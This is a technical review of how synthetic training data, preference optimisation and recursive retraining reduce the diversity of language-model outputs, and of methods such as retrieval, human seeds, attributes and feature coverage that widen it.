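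Language has a heavy tail, meaning that rare items are numerous enough to make up a noticeable share of the total. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of training data, when synthetic data lacks part of this tail.

In a basic model of learning from data, the item ranked i by frequency has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. The student memorises its T training examples, so it answers correctly about items that appeared among them and fails on all others. When it trains on real data, its error falls in proportion to T^(−(1−1/β)). If β is 1.5, eight times as much data halves the error.

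Now suppose the generator never produces anything beyond rank k. The student's error becomes roughly

T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1)).

The second term does not contain T, so adding synthetic data cannot reduce it. With β at 1.5 and a cut at rank 100, the items beyond the cut make up 7.6 per cent of all occurrences, and the student will fail on every one of them. Additional data mostly stops helping once T passes about k^β, which is 1,000 examples in this case. Moving the cut to rank 1,000 lowers the share of missing occurrences to 2.4 per cent.

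Both nucleus sampling and an ordinary finite sample can cause such a cut. A generator trained on T₀ examples will have missed most items beyond a rank of about T₀^(1/β), which adds a term proportional to T₀^(−(1−1/β)) to the student's error. If several generations each train on the previous one's output, each generation adds another such term.

Lowering the temperature makes rare items less likely but still possible. A temperature of 0.7 effectively raises β from 1.5 to about 2.1. A student tested on the real distribution then needs about twenty times as much data to halve its error, up from eight times.

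Even a small share of real data eventually ends the plateau. If a fraction π of the examples is real, the plateau lasts on the order of k^β/π examples, and then the error begins to fall again. For a cut at rank k = 100 and 1 per cent real data, that is about 100,000 examples. During the plateau, a developer could easily conclude that the real data makes no difference.

The memorising student is a reasonable model for isolated facts, since nobody can deduce an obscure poet's birthplace from those of other poets. It is a poor model for skills such as arithmetic, where a student can apply what it learned from common problems to rare ones. The plateau result also assumes that each item has a single correct answer. Dohmatob and colleagues report a weaker effect when answers are probabilistic, as they are in most open-ended conversation.

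### Keeping the original data

Most early results on model collapse assumed that each generation's data replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the internet accumulates instead. They analysed a linear regression with d features and T examples, in which each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². Each generation's model fits the weights and then produces new noisy labels for the next generation.

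If the new labels replace the old ones, the expected error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If the new labels are added to the old ones, the last factor becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This is because the i-th generation's labels make up only 1/i of the data, so their noise shifts the fitted weights by an amount proportional to 1/i, and the error depends on the square of that shift.

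Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which could explain the result by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a case in which the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output. The error then grows without limit, although only logarithmically. The table gives each case's approximate error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generations | New data replaces old | Growing dataset, latest model's output only | Data accumulates |
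|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Their retraining experiments with small language models also found that accumulating data prevented the error from rising. But the theorem is a weak guarantee for rare outputs. It assumes that every generation reuses the original inputs and generates only the labels, so rare kinds of input cannot disappear as they could in a pipeline such as Magpie, where the model also writes the prompts. The theorem also limits only average error, which can stay low even if rare outputs are lost. When the team trained image generators on accumulating pictures of faces, the later models still varied major features such as gender but apparently no longer produced details such as glasses.

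The theorem also leaves out filtering. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated generations in which a verifier with limited reference data selected which samples to keep. When the selected data accumulated, the smallest group in a mixture still lost weight, even though the process as a whole remained stable. When the selected data replaced earlier data, that group vanished at sample sizes of 100 and 300. In a second simulation, with a heavy-tailed distribution, accumulation alone kept the average size of deviations close to its starting value of 2.0, but adding selection reduced it to about 0.24.

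Successive post-training datasets add to some of the earlier data and replace the rest. Olmo 3's developers, for example, kept older prompts but replaced the answers, which could preserve the range of questions while narrowing the range of answers.

### What preference training aims for

Preference optimisation changes the probabilities deliberately. Its usual objective rewards good answers and penalises distance from a reference model, which is normally the model before this stage of training. For one prompt, it maximises

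E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and E is the average over answers from the trained model π. The KL divergence, which is the sum over all answers of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how far π has moved from the reference model π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula.

At the best possible π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

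π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that increases with its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum is unique and that it gives some probability to every answer that has some under the reference. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one or a few outputs. But an answer's probability can be above zero and still be too small for the answer to appear in practice. If β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 point multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

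### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human judges prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. The paper represents this tendency by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y).

The first term is the answer's real merit. The second uses the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical the answer is, and α is the weight that judges give to it. A noise term in the original formula depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Putting this reward into the optimum above gives

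π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so training only raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but the change is built into the model. If α/β equals 1, a 90/10 split becomes 81:1, or about 98.8/1.2. The judges in this example consider both answers equally good, but they slightly prefer the familiar, and training amplifies that preference in favour of the common answer.

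To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 (standard error 0.07) with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

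They also checked four preference datasets against five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in about 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This second test did not match answers for correctness, so the more probable answers may have been preferred partly because they were better. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so the pattern is not limited to human judges.

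The estimates of α cannot be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be only 1.03, and the rarer answer in a 90/10 split would fall from 10 to about 9.4 per cent. With β at 0.001, the exponent would be about 3.9, and the rarer answer would fall to about 0.02 per cent. The evidence for the bias is good, but its effect on diversity depends heavily on the penalty and the length of the answers.

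Typicality bias would narrow a model's answers even if people had written and judged all of the data. Collecting more judgements would not remove the bias, because the new ones would be skewed in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point too, but also reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match. Other parts of training can therefore outweigh the bias.

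### Repeated curation

People also select outputs outside formal preference training, for example when they publish the best of several generated images. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modelled repeated training on such selections in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the current model produces K candidates, and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward. The next model trains only on the picks.

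With a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to the original probability times exp(t·r), which is the optimum of KL-regularised training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selecting preferred outputs are therefore equivalent to one round of preference training with β = 0.1, although no one computes a reward or compares the model with a reference. With K candidates, one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K, so the process is slower when K is small.

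In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another, so whether a rare output survives depends on its reward. If the rarer answer in a 90/10 split has a reward 0.2 lower than the common one, and the number of candidates is very large, its share falls to 1.5 per cent after ten rounds. If its reward is 0.2 higher, its share rises to 45 per cent after ten rounds and 86 per cent after twenty.

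Real or original data again limits the loss of rare outputs. If half of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution, no output can fall below half of its reference probability, so a behaviour with a reference probability of 1 per cent stays at 0.5 per cent or more. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on the overall KL divergence from the reference, which applies if the share of curated data is small enough (less than a quarter when each pick is made from four candidates).

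These results assume a model that can represent any distribution and learns it without sampling error. They also assume a fixed reward with a maximum, and the convergence proof requires the initial model to give some probability to outputs that reach that maximum. The team tested the theory on toy data and small images. When the reward was a classifier's confidence, which does not target any one class, the proportions of the ten image classes became steadily more unequal. Adding real images kept them roughly equal.

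In practice the reward is not fixed, because developers change judges, principles and reward models between model versions. Users' tastes may also shift as they get used to generated text. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and a collapse in diversity as the main risks.

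### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the objective itself. From the optimum above, they compute the ratio between any two answers:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

With a weak penalty, tiny differences in reward can largely determine the target distribution. At a low β such as 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by about 22,000. If a judge model scores two good stories 0.81 and 0.80, the target distribution consists almost entirely of the first.

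When two answers get equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer gets the same reward. Suppose the reference model gives wrong answers 60 per cent of the time, a common proof 36 per cent of the time and an unusual proof 4 per cent of the time. With a small β, the target is close to 90 per cent common proof and 10 per cent unusual proof, so the unusual proof becomes more frequent. But if the unusual proof started at 0.04 per cent, it would appear in the target only about once in 900 answers. Lowering β further would not change that, because the target's single peak comes from the one already present among the reference model's correct answers.

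These results describe the target distribution of training, and they hold for any training algorithm. Actual training can lose more diversity than they predict. A proof with a 4 per cent probability is absent from a group of eight attempts 72 per cent of the time. Most groups therefore reinforce only the common proof, and the relative probability of the two proofs can drift by chance.

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss of variety to attribute to the objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to reverse KL divergence, the version in the objective above. Reverse KL penalises a model for producing outputs that are improbable under the target, but penalises it only lightly for leaving outputs out. Forward KL penalises omissions heavily, so many researchers expect it to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that using forward KL as the penalty also changes the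 target distribution, and that the new target may also have a single peak.

If the model can represent the target distribution, a perfect optimiser reaches it under either version of the divergence, and only the target's shape matters. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal outcome, in which all valid answers keep their original proportions and all invalid ones disappear. With a small β, training favours the reachable distribution with the fewest invalid answers. This distribution often repeats a few safe answers, because a model can avoid mistakes more easily that way than by covering every valid answer. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about particular networks.

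*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which has no term for covering several good outcomes. On this view, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully. The two explanations are compatible because one concerns the objective's optimum and the other concerns the pressure the reward term exerts during training.

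### How post-training departs from these models

In the recursive theorems, each generation generally learns only from its training data. Post-training starts from a base model, and developers usually return to a base model for each new product instead of training the same model through dozens of synthetic generations. A behaviour missing from the SFT data can therefore still be available when a user asks for it directly. The formulas for temperature and preference do not require a long chain of generations, so they apply more directly to a single round of post-training.

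Most of the theorems also assume that a model learns from its own earlier version. In SFT, the teacher is often a different model, so the student may gain behaviours it lacked. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research exists on the long-term effects of such exchanges. If two teachers lack different behaviours, a mix of their answers can cover some of what each one lacks.

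The preference formulas assume that rewards are finite and that training reaches the optimum. The first assumption can fail in DPO when one kind of answer wins every comparison, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings, because the implied difference in reward is then infinite. Developers also stop training long before the optimum, so the model may keep more of its original variety than the formulas predict.

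## Popularity bias in generated datasets and the effect of human direction

Popularity bias is a generator's tendency to give well-known topics, entities and answers a larger share of its text than they have in comparable human text. The comparison with human text is needed because human writers also mention famous companies more often than obscure ones. Researchers can measure this bias in a dataset before they train any model on it.

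Developers can reduce popularity bias by deciding what the data should cover. They can supply example tasks, lists of subjects, required attributes or source documents, or review what a model proposes. This human direction usually also gives the model a different input for each example, so many experiments show that varied input helps but not that a person needs to choose it.

### Why a fixed prompt repeats itself

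Suppose a developer wants 8,000 product reviews and sends a model the same prompt 8,000 times. The model generates each review independently from the same distribution, with no record of which products it has already covered. If it picks one famous brand 5 per cent of the time, that brand will appear in about 400 reviews, while many obscure products may not appear at all.

A single generated review would not reveal this lack of variety. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described samples from language models as "silently collapsed" because each one looks fine, but together they cover a tiny part of what a person might think of. Karpathy's examples were ChatGPT's jokes, of which Karpathy reckoned there were about three, and ten reflections on the same book chapter that all come out alike.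 Karpathy gave no measurements, but suggested that developers might tolerate the problem because most tasks don't require varied answers. It matters more when developers use the same models to generate training data.

Changing the prompt changes the calculation. Let c be some context that the developer adds, such as a product description, and let x be the model's output. Across the whole dataset, the probability of x is

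p(x) = Σ p(c) · p(x | c),

where the sum runs over all the contexts. The model still determines p(x | c), but the developer sets p(c) and can give an obscure product as many prompts as a famous one. The entropy of the outputs splits in the same way:

H(x) = H(x | c) + I(x; c).

H(x | c) is the average variety among outputs that share a context. I(x; c), the mutual information, is the variety that comes from changing the context. It is zero if the prompt is fixed or the outputs don't depend on the context, and it can't exceed the entropy of the contexts. Seven equally common contexts can therefore add at most 2.8 bits, and 740 can add at most 9.5.

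### Generating from retrieved documents

*SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) compared a fixed prompt with prompts that each contained a different document. The prompts were used to generate training data for small text classifiers on six tasks, such as classifying headlines by topic, classifying reviews by product category and detecting humorous questions. The main model used to generate the data was Llama 2 Chat 13B, released in 2023, so the size of the effects may be different with current models.

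In the fixed-prompt method, the researchers sampled repeatedly from the teacher using a prompt with an instruction, a label and 32 human-written examples. In the retrieval method, they used each human-written example as a search query in a large collection of news articles or product listings. The teacher then rewrote each retrieved document into an example with the required label. Given a listing for a laptop microphone, it wrote a review that mentioned the right-angled plug and some distortion when the speaker moved around. With the fixed prompt, it wrote a review of an external drive that called the drive fast, complained about the instructions and gave almost no other detail.

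Divekar and Durrett counted the names in 8,000 product reviews from each source.

| | Human reviews | Retrieved documents | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different organisations | 3,943 | 2,718 | 480 |
| Different people | 3,952 | 1,528 | 400 |
| All mentions of organisations | 7,233 | 3,991 | 775 |
| Share of the human reviews' entities that also appear | – | 12% | 5% |
| The same share, weighted by frequency in the human reviews | – | 35% | 23% |

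Much of the fixed prompt's shortfall arises because its reviews rarely name entities. They mention organisations about once per ten reviews, compared with nine times per ten human reviews. Each organisation named appears 1.6 times on average, slightly less than the 1.8 times in human reviews. The last two rows give evidence of popularity bias. The fixed prompt reached only 5 per cent of the entities in the human reviews, but these accounted for 23 per cent of all mentions, so they were mostly the well-known ones. Any small sample will favour common names to some extent, and the retrieval data has a weaker version of the same pattern.

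Retrieval also raised entity entropy, the entropy of the distribution of names, far above the fixed prompt's level on both tasks where Divekar and Durrett plotted it. It brought self-BLEU close to that of human text. However, the product reviews generated with retrieval named fewer than 40 per cent as many different people as the human reviews did, so Divekar and Durrett's conclusion that their method "eliminates popularity bias" is too strong.

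The gain in student accuracy was much smaller. Classifiers trained on the retrieval data averaged 81.4 per cent over the six tasks, compared with 80.1 per cent for those trained on thousands of fixed-prompt examples. Retrieval did slightly worse than the fixed prompt on the two tasks that involved news topics. With Claude Instant as the teacher, retrieval's advantage was 3.2 points. Classifiers trained only on the human-written examples used as seeds, between 200 and 1,150 per task, averaged 80.3 per cent, so the fixed-prompt examples were no more useful than the seeds. Classifiers trained on each task's full human dataset averaged 89.4 per cent.

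Using retrieved documents sometimes made an example fit its label less well. A classifier trained on human data assigned the intended category to 88 per cent of the fixed-prompt product reviews, but only 72 per cent of those generated with retrieval. Some of the mismatches were probably errors, and others were borderline cases that help a student model learn the boundary between two categories. When Divekar and Durrett discarded the 17 per cent of examples that were easiest to classify, the average accuracy of students trained on the Llama retrieval data rose by 2.4 points across the three tasks with more than two categories. For students trained on the Llama fixed-prompt data, it fell by 27.6 points, including a drop of 36.1 points on headlines.

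The documents also have to suit the task. When the researchers picked news articles at random instead of searching for relevant ones, entity entropy on a news-topic task rose from 6.72 to 7.07, but student accuracy fell from 85.4 to 35.6 per cent. An article about a bank merger is poor material for an example about sport. Random articles did no harm on a task about political bias, because the teacher could rewrite almost any news story in a biased tone. Selecting data by entity entropy alone would have favoured the random articles on both tasks.

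### Human seeds

Many pipelines start from human-written examples, or seeds, as Self-Instruct did with its 175 tasks. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the transport-based diversity score described earlier, tested how much the number of seeds matters. They used GSM8K, whose training set contains about 7,400 human-written school mathematics problems. For each dataset, they took between 0.1 and 10 per cent of these problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write variations, keeping the datasets about the same size. The dataset with the fewest seeds used seven problems with 999 variations each, and the one with the most used about 740 problems with nine variations each. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions.

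The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K's held-out problems. Across the seven datasets, accuracy correlated strongly with the diversity score (0.973) but not significantly with fidelity, which measures how closely the problems resemble a reference set. Telling GPT-4.1 to be creative with names and contexts and sampling at a high temperature of 1.5 did not make up for having too few seeds.

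Each dataset also included its seeds, so the broader ones contained more human-written problems. Those extra problems could have caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues addressed this with an eighth dataset with one variation of every training problem and none of the originals. The model trained on it did better than one trained on GSM8K's own training set, so the range of problems seems to matter more than whether people wrote the final wording.

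All the seeds came from people, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether 740 problems invented by a model would work as well. The seeds and the test questions also came from the same collection, so additional seeds would bring in the kinds of problem the test contains and might help less on a different test.

### Attributes, taxonomies and personas

A developer can specify the properties that examples should have instead of writing the examples. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues did this with AttrPrompt in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023). Each prompt to ChatGPT specifies a combination of attributes, such as subtopic, location, length and writing style. Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 different prompts. On classification tasks where a text can have several labels, the method outperformed a simpler prompt on every metric the researchers used.

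Divekar and Durrett later compared AttrPrompt with other methods on AG News, a set of news summaries on four topics. They trained the same small classifier on 6,000 examples from each source. The ranges cover four versions of their own method.

| Source of the examples | Entity entropy | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 6.6 | 17.1 | 90.8 |
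| Retrieved documents, rewritten | 6.7–7.2 | 23.7–34.2 | 84.1–86.0 |
| Retrieved documents, not rewritten | 8.1 | 56.5 | 82.7 |
| Specified attributes | 6.0 | 39.8 | 79.8 |

AttrPrompt had the lowest entity entropy of the four methods. A likely reason is that a prompt for a formal business story set in Europe still leaves the model to choose the company, and it can pick a famous one, whereas a retrieved article supplies the name. However, the methods also used different teachers, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

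Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, separated style attributes from topic attributes. Their task was intent classification, in which a model identifies what a chatbot user wants, such as to change a booking. The topic attributes included the destination and the number of travellers. The style attributes described how the user writes, for instance in short keywords, slang or blunt commands. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 1,000 dialogues for each condition. The researchers trained two classifiers for each of two datasets, one from a company's trip-planning chatbot and one public.

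| Accuracy (%) | No attributes | Topic only | Style only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data, Llama 3.2 1B | 66.0 | 71.5 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Company data, DistilRoBERTa | 63.4 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Public data, Llama 3.2 1B | 74.8 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| Public data, DistilRoBERTa | 79.5 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 78.5 |

Varying the style helped in all four cases. Varying the topic helped Llama but harmed DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model. In a further test, the researchers kept synthetic training data for two intents and replaced the rest with human data. Average F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.38 on those two intents. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4.1 mini's writing style instead of the users' requests, which may explain why varying the style helped.

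Varying the topic had little chance to help here, because a request to change a flight has the same intent whether the flight goes to Rome or Lima. A general assistant has to know something about both cities, so varying style may not help more than varying topic when training one. The comparison also doesn't show whether people or a model should choose the attributes, because both shaped each set. People defined the topic attributes and a model listed their possible values, while a model proposed the writing styles and people revised them.

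A taxonomy directs coverage of subjects more systematically. *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (2024) describes GLAN, a method in which GPT-4 drafts a taxonomy of human knowledge, divided into fields, sub-fields and disciplines, and people check it. The remaining steps are automatic: GPT-4 lists the subjects within each discipline, writes a syllabus for each subject with class sessions and key concepts, and writes homework questions from random combinations of sessions and concepts.

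This structure lets a developer generate as many questions about soil science as about computing, whatever their shares in the model's usual output. Its designers expected the random combinations to ensure coverage and diversity. But the model generates no questions about a discipline missing from the tree, and it can still reuse the best-known example within a class session.

Prompts can use personas to vary who is making a request. One prompt might ask for a mathematics problem that a beekeeper would pose, and another for one that a tax lawyer would pose. Persona Hub, a 2024 project by Chan and colleagues, uses one billion distinct personas to capture different professional and personal perspectives, according to Abbasiantaeb and colleagues. No team could write or review that many, so people can direct such a collection only through the process that generates it. If the model has one stock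 idea of what a beekeeper asks, the data will also be less varied than the number of personas suggests.

### Finding gaps in a model's internal features

Software can also look for gaps in a dataset without a person listing what should be there. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Less is Enough* with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable patterns. It takes the model's internal numbers x, computes a much longer list z = ReLU(xW), and reconstructs x as zWᵀ. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large values in z, so only a few entries are active for any text. Each entry is a feature, and one was active on requests for help with cheating in exams.

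The method, FAC Synthesis, compares a starting dataset with a larger reference collection for the same task. GPT-4o mini decides which features are relevant to the task. Feature activation coverage is then

FAC = (relevant features active in the dataset) / (relevant features active in the reference collection).

A feature counts as covered when at least one example activates it strongly enough, so rare features have the same weight as common ones. For each missing feature, a model writes a few candidate texts from a description of the feature. The method then shows the model one candidate that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, as a contrast, and keeps the new examples that activate it most.

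On toxicity detection, the resulting data gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 62.6 per cent, against 58.8 for the best of seven other synthetic methods and 49.6 for the full human-labelled dataset. In instruction following, 2,000 examples gave a win rate comparable to Magpie's with 300,000. Li and colleagues also varied the share of missing features they covered, from 30 to 100 per cent, while keeping the total at 200 examples. Toxicity detection improved with coverage, so the gain did not come from the amount of data.

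Data built from Llama 3.1 8B's missing features helped other models as well as Llama. It raised toxicity scores by 10 points for Llama, 20 for a Mistral model and 17 for a Qwen model.

These results are good evidence that a person doesn't have to choose each topic. Someone still has to choose the reference collection, and a behaviour can be identified as missing only if it occurs in that collection and the autoencoder has a feature for it. Li and colleagues add that features from a single layer of the model may be too simple for complex reasoning, as their early results on mathematics and programming suggested.

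### Candidate answers in preference data

Judges can only choose among the answers a developer shows them. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith. If all four candidate replies are secular, judges cannot express that preference, however many judgements the developer collects.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) found that this happens with ordinary requests. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India on 60 everyday prompts, each with four replies. They had selected three to vary along a known dimension of human values, with one at each end and one balanced. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default reply. The two main dimensions come from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the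 other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

In every country, people's choices were spread widely across both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 models give open-ended answers to the same prompts, and a GPT-4o judge scored the answers on the same dimensions. In English, nearly every model's average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, which held only 41 per cent of people's scores. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Raising the sampling temperature did not consistently widen the range of values.

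The comparison may overstate the gap, because people chose from replies that the researchers had selected for contrast, while the models wrote their own. The main analysis also excluded cases in which a person preferred Llama's default reply, which is a typical model answer. However, the models' replies were narrow even without comparison to the survey. Four independent samples from one model included a traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time.

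To get more varied candidates, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The prompt named no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53 per cent. If every prompt had the same chance of a traditional reply, the original 15 per cent would imply a chance of about 4 per cent per sample, and a developer would need about 23 independent samples to have a 60 per cent chance of getting one.

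The researchers then tested whether models could learn the missing preferences. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and prepared three sets of replies: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the original replies from 21 models, and jointly written replies from Llama 3.3 70B. The GPT-4o judge picked the reply that best fitted a given value, such as traditional or self-expression. The researchers trained two Llama models on each set with SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method, and measured how often the judge preferred each model's replies after training to its replies before.

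With independent samples, the results stayed close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 models. With jointly written candidates, they rose to roughly 70 to 90 per cent. Asking one model for replies that differ therefore helped much more than drawing on more models. The test shows that the candidates limited what the models could learn. Because the same GPT-4o judge chose the preferred replies and scored the outcome, the test does not measure how well the models would learn from people.

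Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three jointly written replies and one default reply. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how divided people's preferences were.

### Human choice and varied input

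One of Divekar and Durrett's experiments comes closer than the others to isolating the human contribution. They kept the teacher and the document collections the same and changed who wrote the seed examples. In some versions, Llama 2 wrote the seeds, either with no human examples or with five or fifteen per category to imitate. In another, people wrote all 50 to 100 seeds per category. The figures are averages over the six tasks.

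| Human examples per category | Student accuracy (%), seeds used only to find documents | Student accuracy (%), seeds also shown to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| 15 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| 50–100 | 77.3 | 81.4 |

Human seeds beat model-written ones by 9 to 12 points, and five examples per category recovered much of the difference. But the human seeds came from the same datasets as the test questions, so they may have helped because they matched the test rather than because people are better at deciding what a dataset should cover.

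The other experiments mostly show the value of varied input. Random documents provided variety without anyone choosing them, and they worked on the task they suited. In the GSM8K study, the researchers simply took the first problems in the training set. FAC Synthesis and joint sampling widened coverage with very little human choice.

Models often draft taxonomies and personas, which could move popularity bias from the examples to the list. Writing a list gives some protection, because the model has the earlier items in its context and is less likely to repeat them. However, the variety a model supplies can still be shallow. In SunGen, an earlier method that Divekar and Durrett examined, a model invented a film title and then wrote a review of that film. The reviews were more varied than human reviews in their wording (self-BLEU of 15.4 against 27.9, where lower is more varied) but less varied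 in the entities they mentioned (entity entropy of 4.9 against 7.5). Simply asking a model for unusual answers has a similar weakness, since it tends to replace one common answer with another.

Human review is most practical for the list of disciplines. A specialist can read several hundred names and notice that one is missing, but would struggle to notice the same gap in a million generated questions.

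People also favour some answers over others. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, scores in every country clustered around the balanced replies, and Olmo 3's developers had to limit four role-play characters that kept recurring in prompts from real users. Karpathy told Patel that adults, too, keep returning to the same thoughts, and recommended talking to other people for variety. A taxonomy that five colleagues check may therefore have the same gaps as their knowledge. A large collection of documents draws on many more writers, but it will still contain little about subjects that few people write about.

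## Experiments that retrain models on their own outputs

Researchers can test predictions about recursive training by generating data from a model, retraining on that data, and repeating the process for several rounds. The experiments differ mainly in how much human data stays in the training set and whether each round starts from the original model or the previous round's weights.

### Vocabulary, syntax and meaning

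In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo, Shang and colleagues trained six generations of OPT-350M, a small language model from 2022, on three writing tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. The first model learned from human text. Each later one started from a fresh copy of OPT-350M and learned only from its predecessor's outputs, although the prompts still came from the human datasets.

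Each diversity score covers the outputs for a whole test set together, so the results mainly reflect variety across prompts. Vocabulary diversity is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. Syntactic diversity is the distance between trees that represent the grammatical relations in each sentence. Diversity of meaning is measured by embedding distance. All scores are percentages of the maximum.

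| | Human text | First model (trained on human text) | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: news | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Vocabulary: abstracts | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Vocabulary: stories | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Syntax: news | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Syntax: abstracts | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Syntax: stories | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Meaning: news | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Meaning: abstracts | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
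| Meaning: stories | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, vocabulary narrowed on every task, while the range of meanings hardly changed. Much of the narrowing happened before any model was trained on synthetic text. For stories, the first model accounts for 26 of the 32 points of vocabulary diversity lost. The likely causes are a small model and low sampling temperatures (0.7 for stories and 0.3 for summaries). Sampling at such temperatures narrows the data further each round.

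They conclude that creative tasks lose diversity fastest. Between the first and sixth models, the score for syntactic diversity fits this conclusion, falling by 54 per cent for stories and 50 per cent for news. The score for vocabulary shows the opposite pattern, falling by 13 per cent for stories, 28 per cent for news and 39 per cent for abstracts.

Common patterns also displaced other content. Many human-written abstracts include a link to code or data, but one sample abstract from the third model consists mostly of links and notices about test sets and licences.

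Guo and colleagues then tested two changes to the training data for stories. When they discarded the 20 per cent of synthetic stories that a classifier rated least grammatical, diversity fell considerably faster, presumably because the classifier favoured ordinary sentences. When they added new human stories each round, making up about a fifth of the training set, the decline slowed only slightly.

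### Properties of the human data

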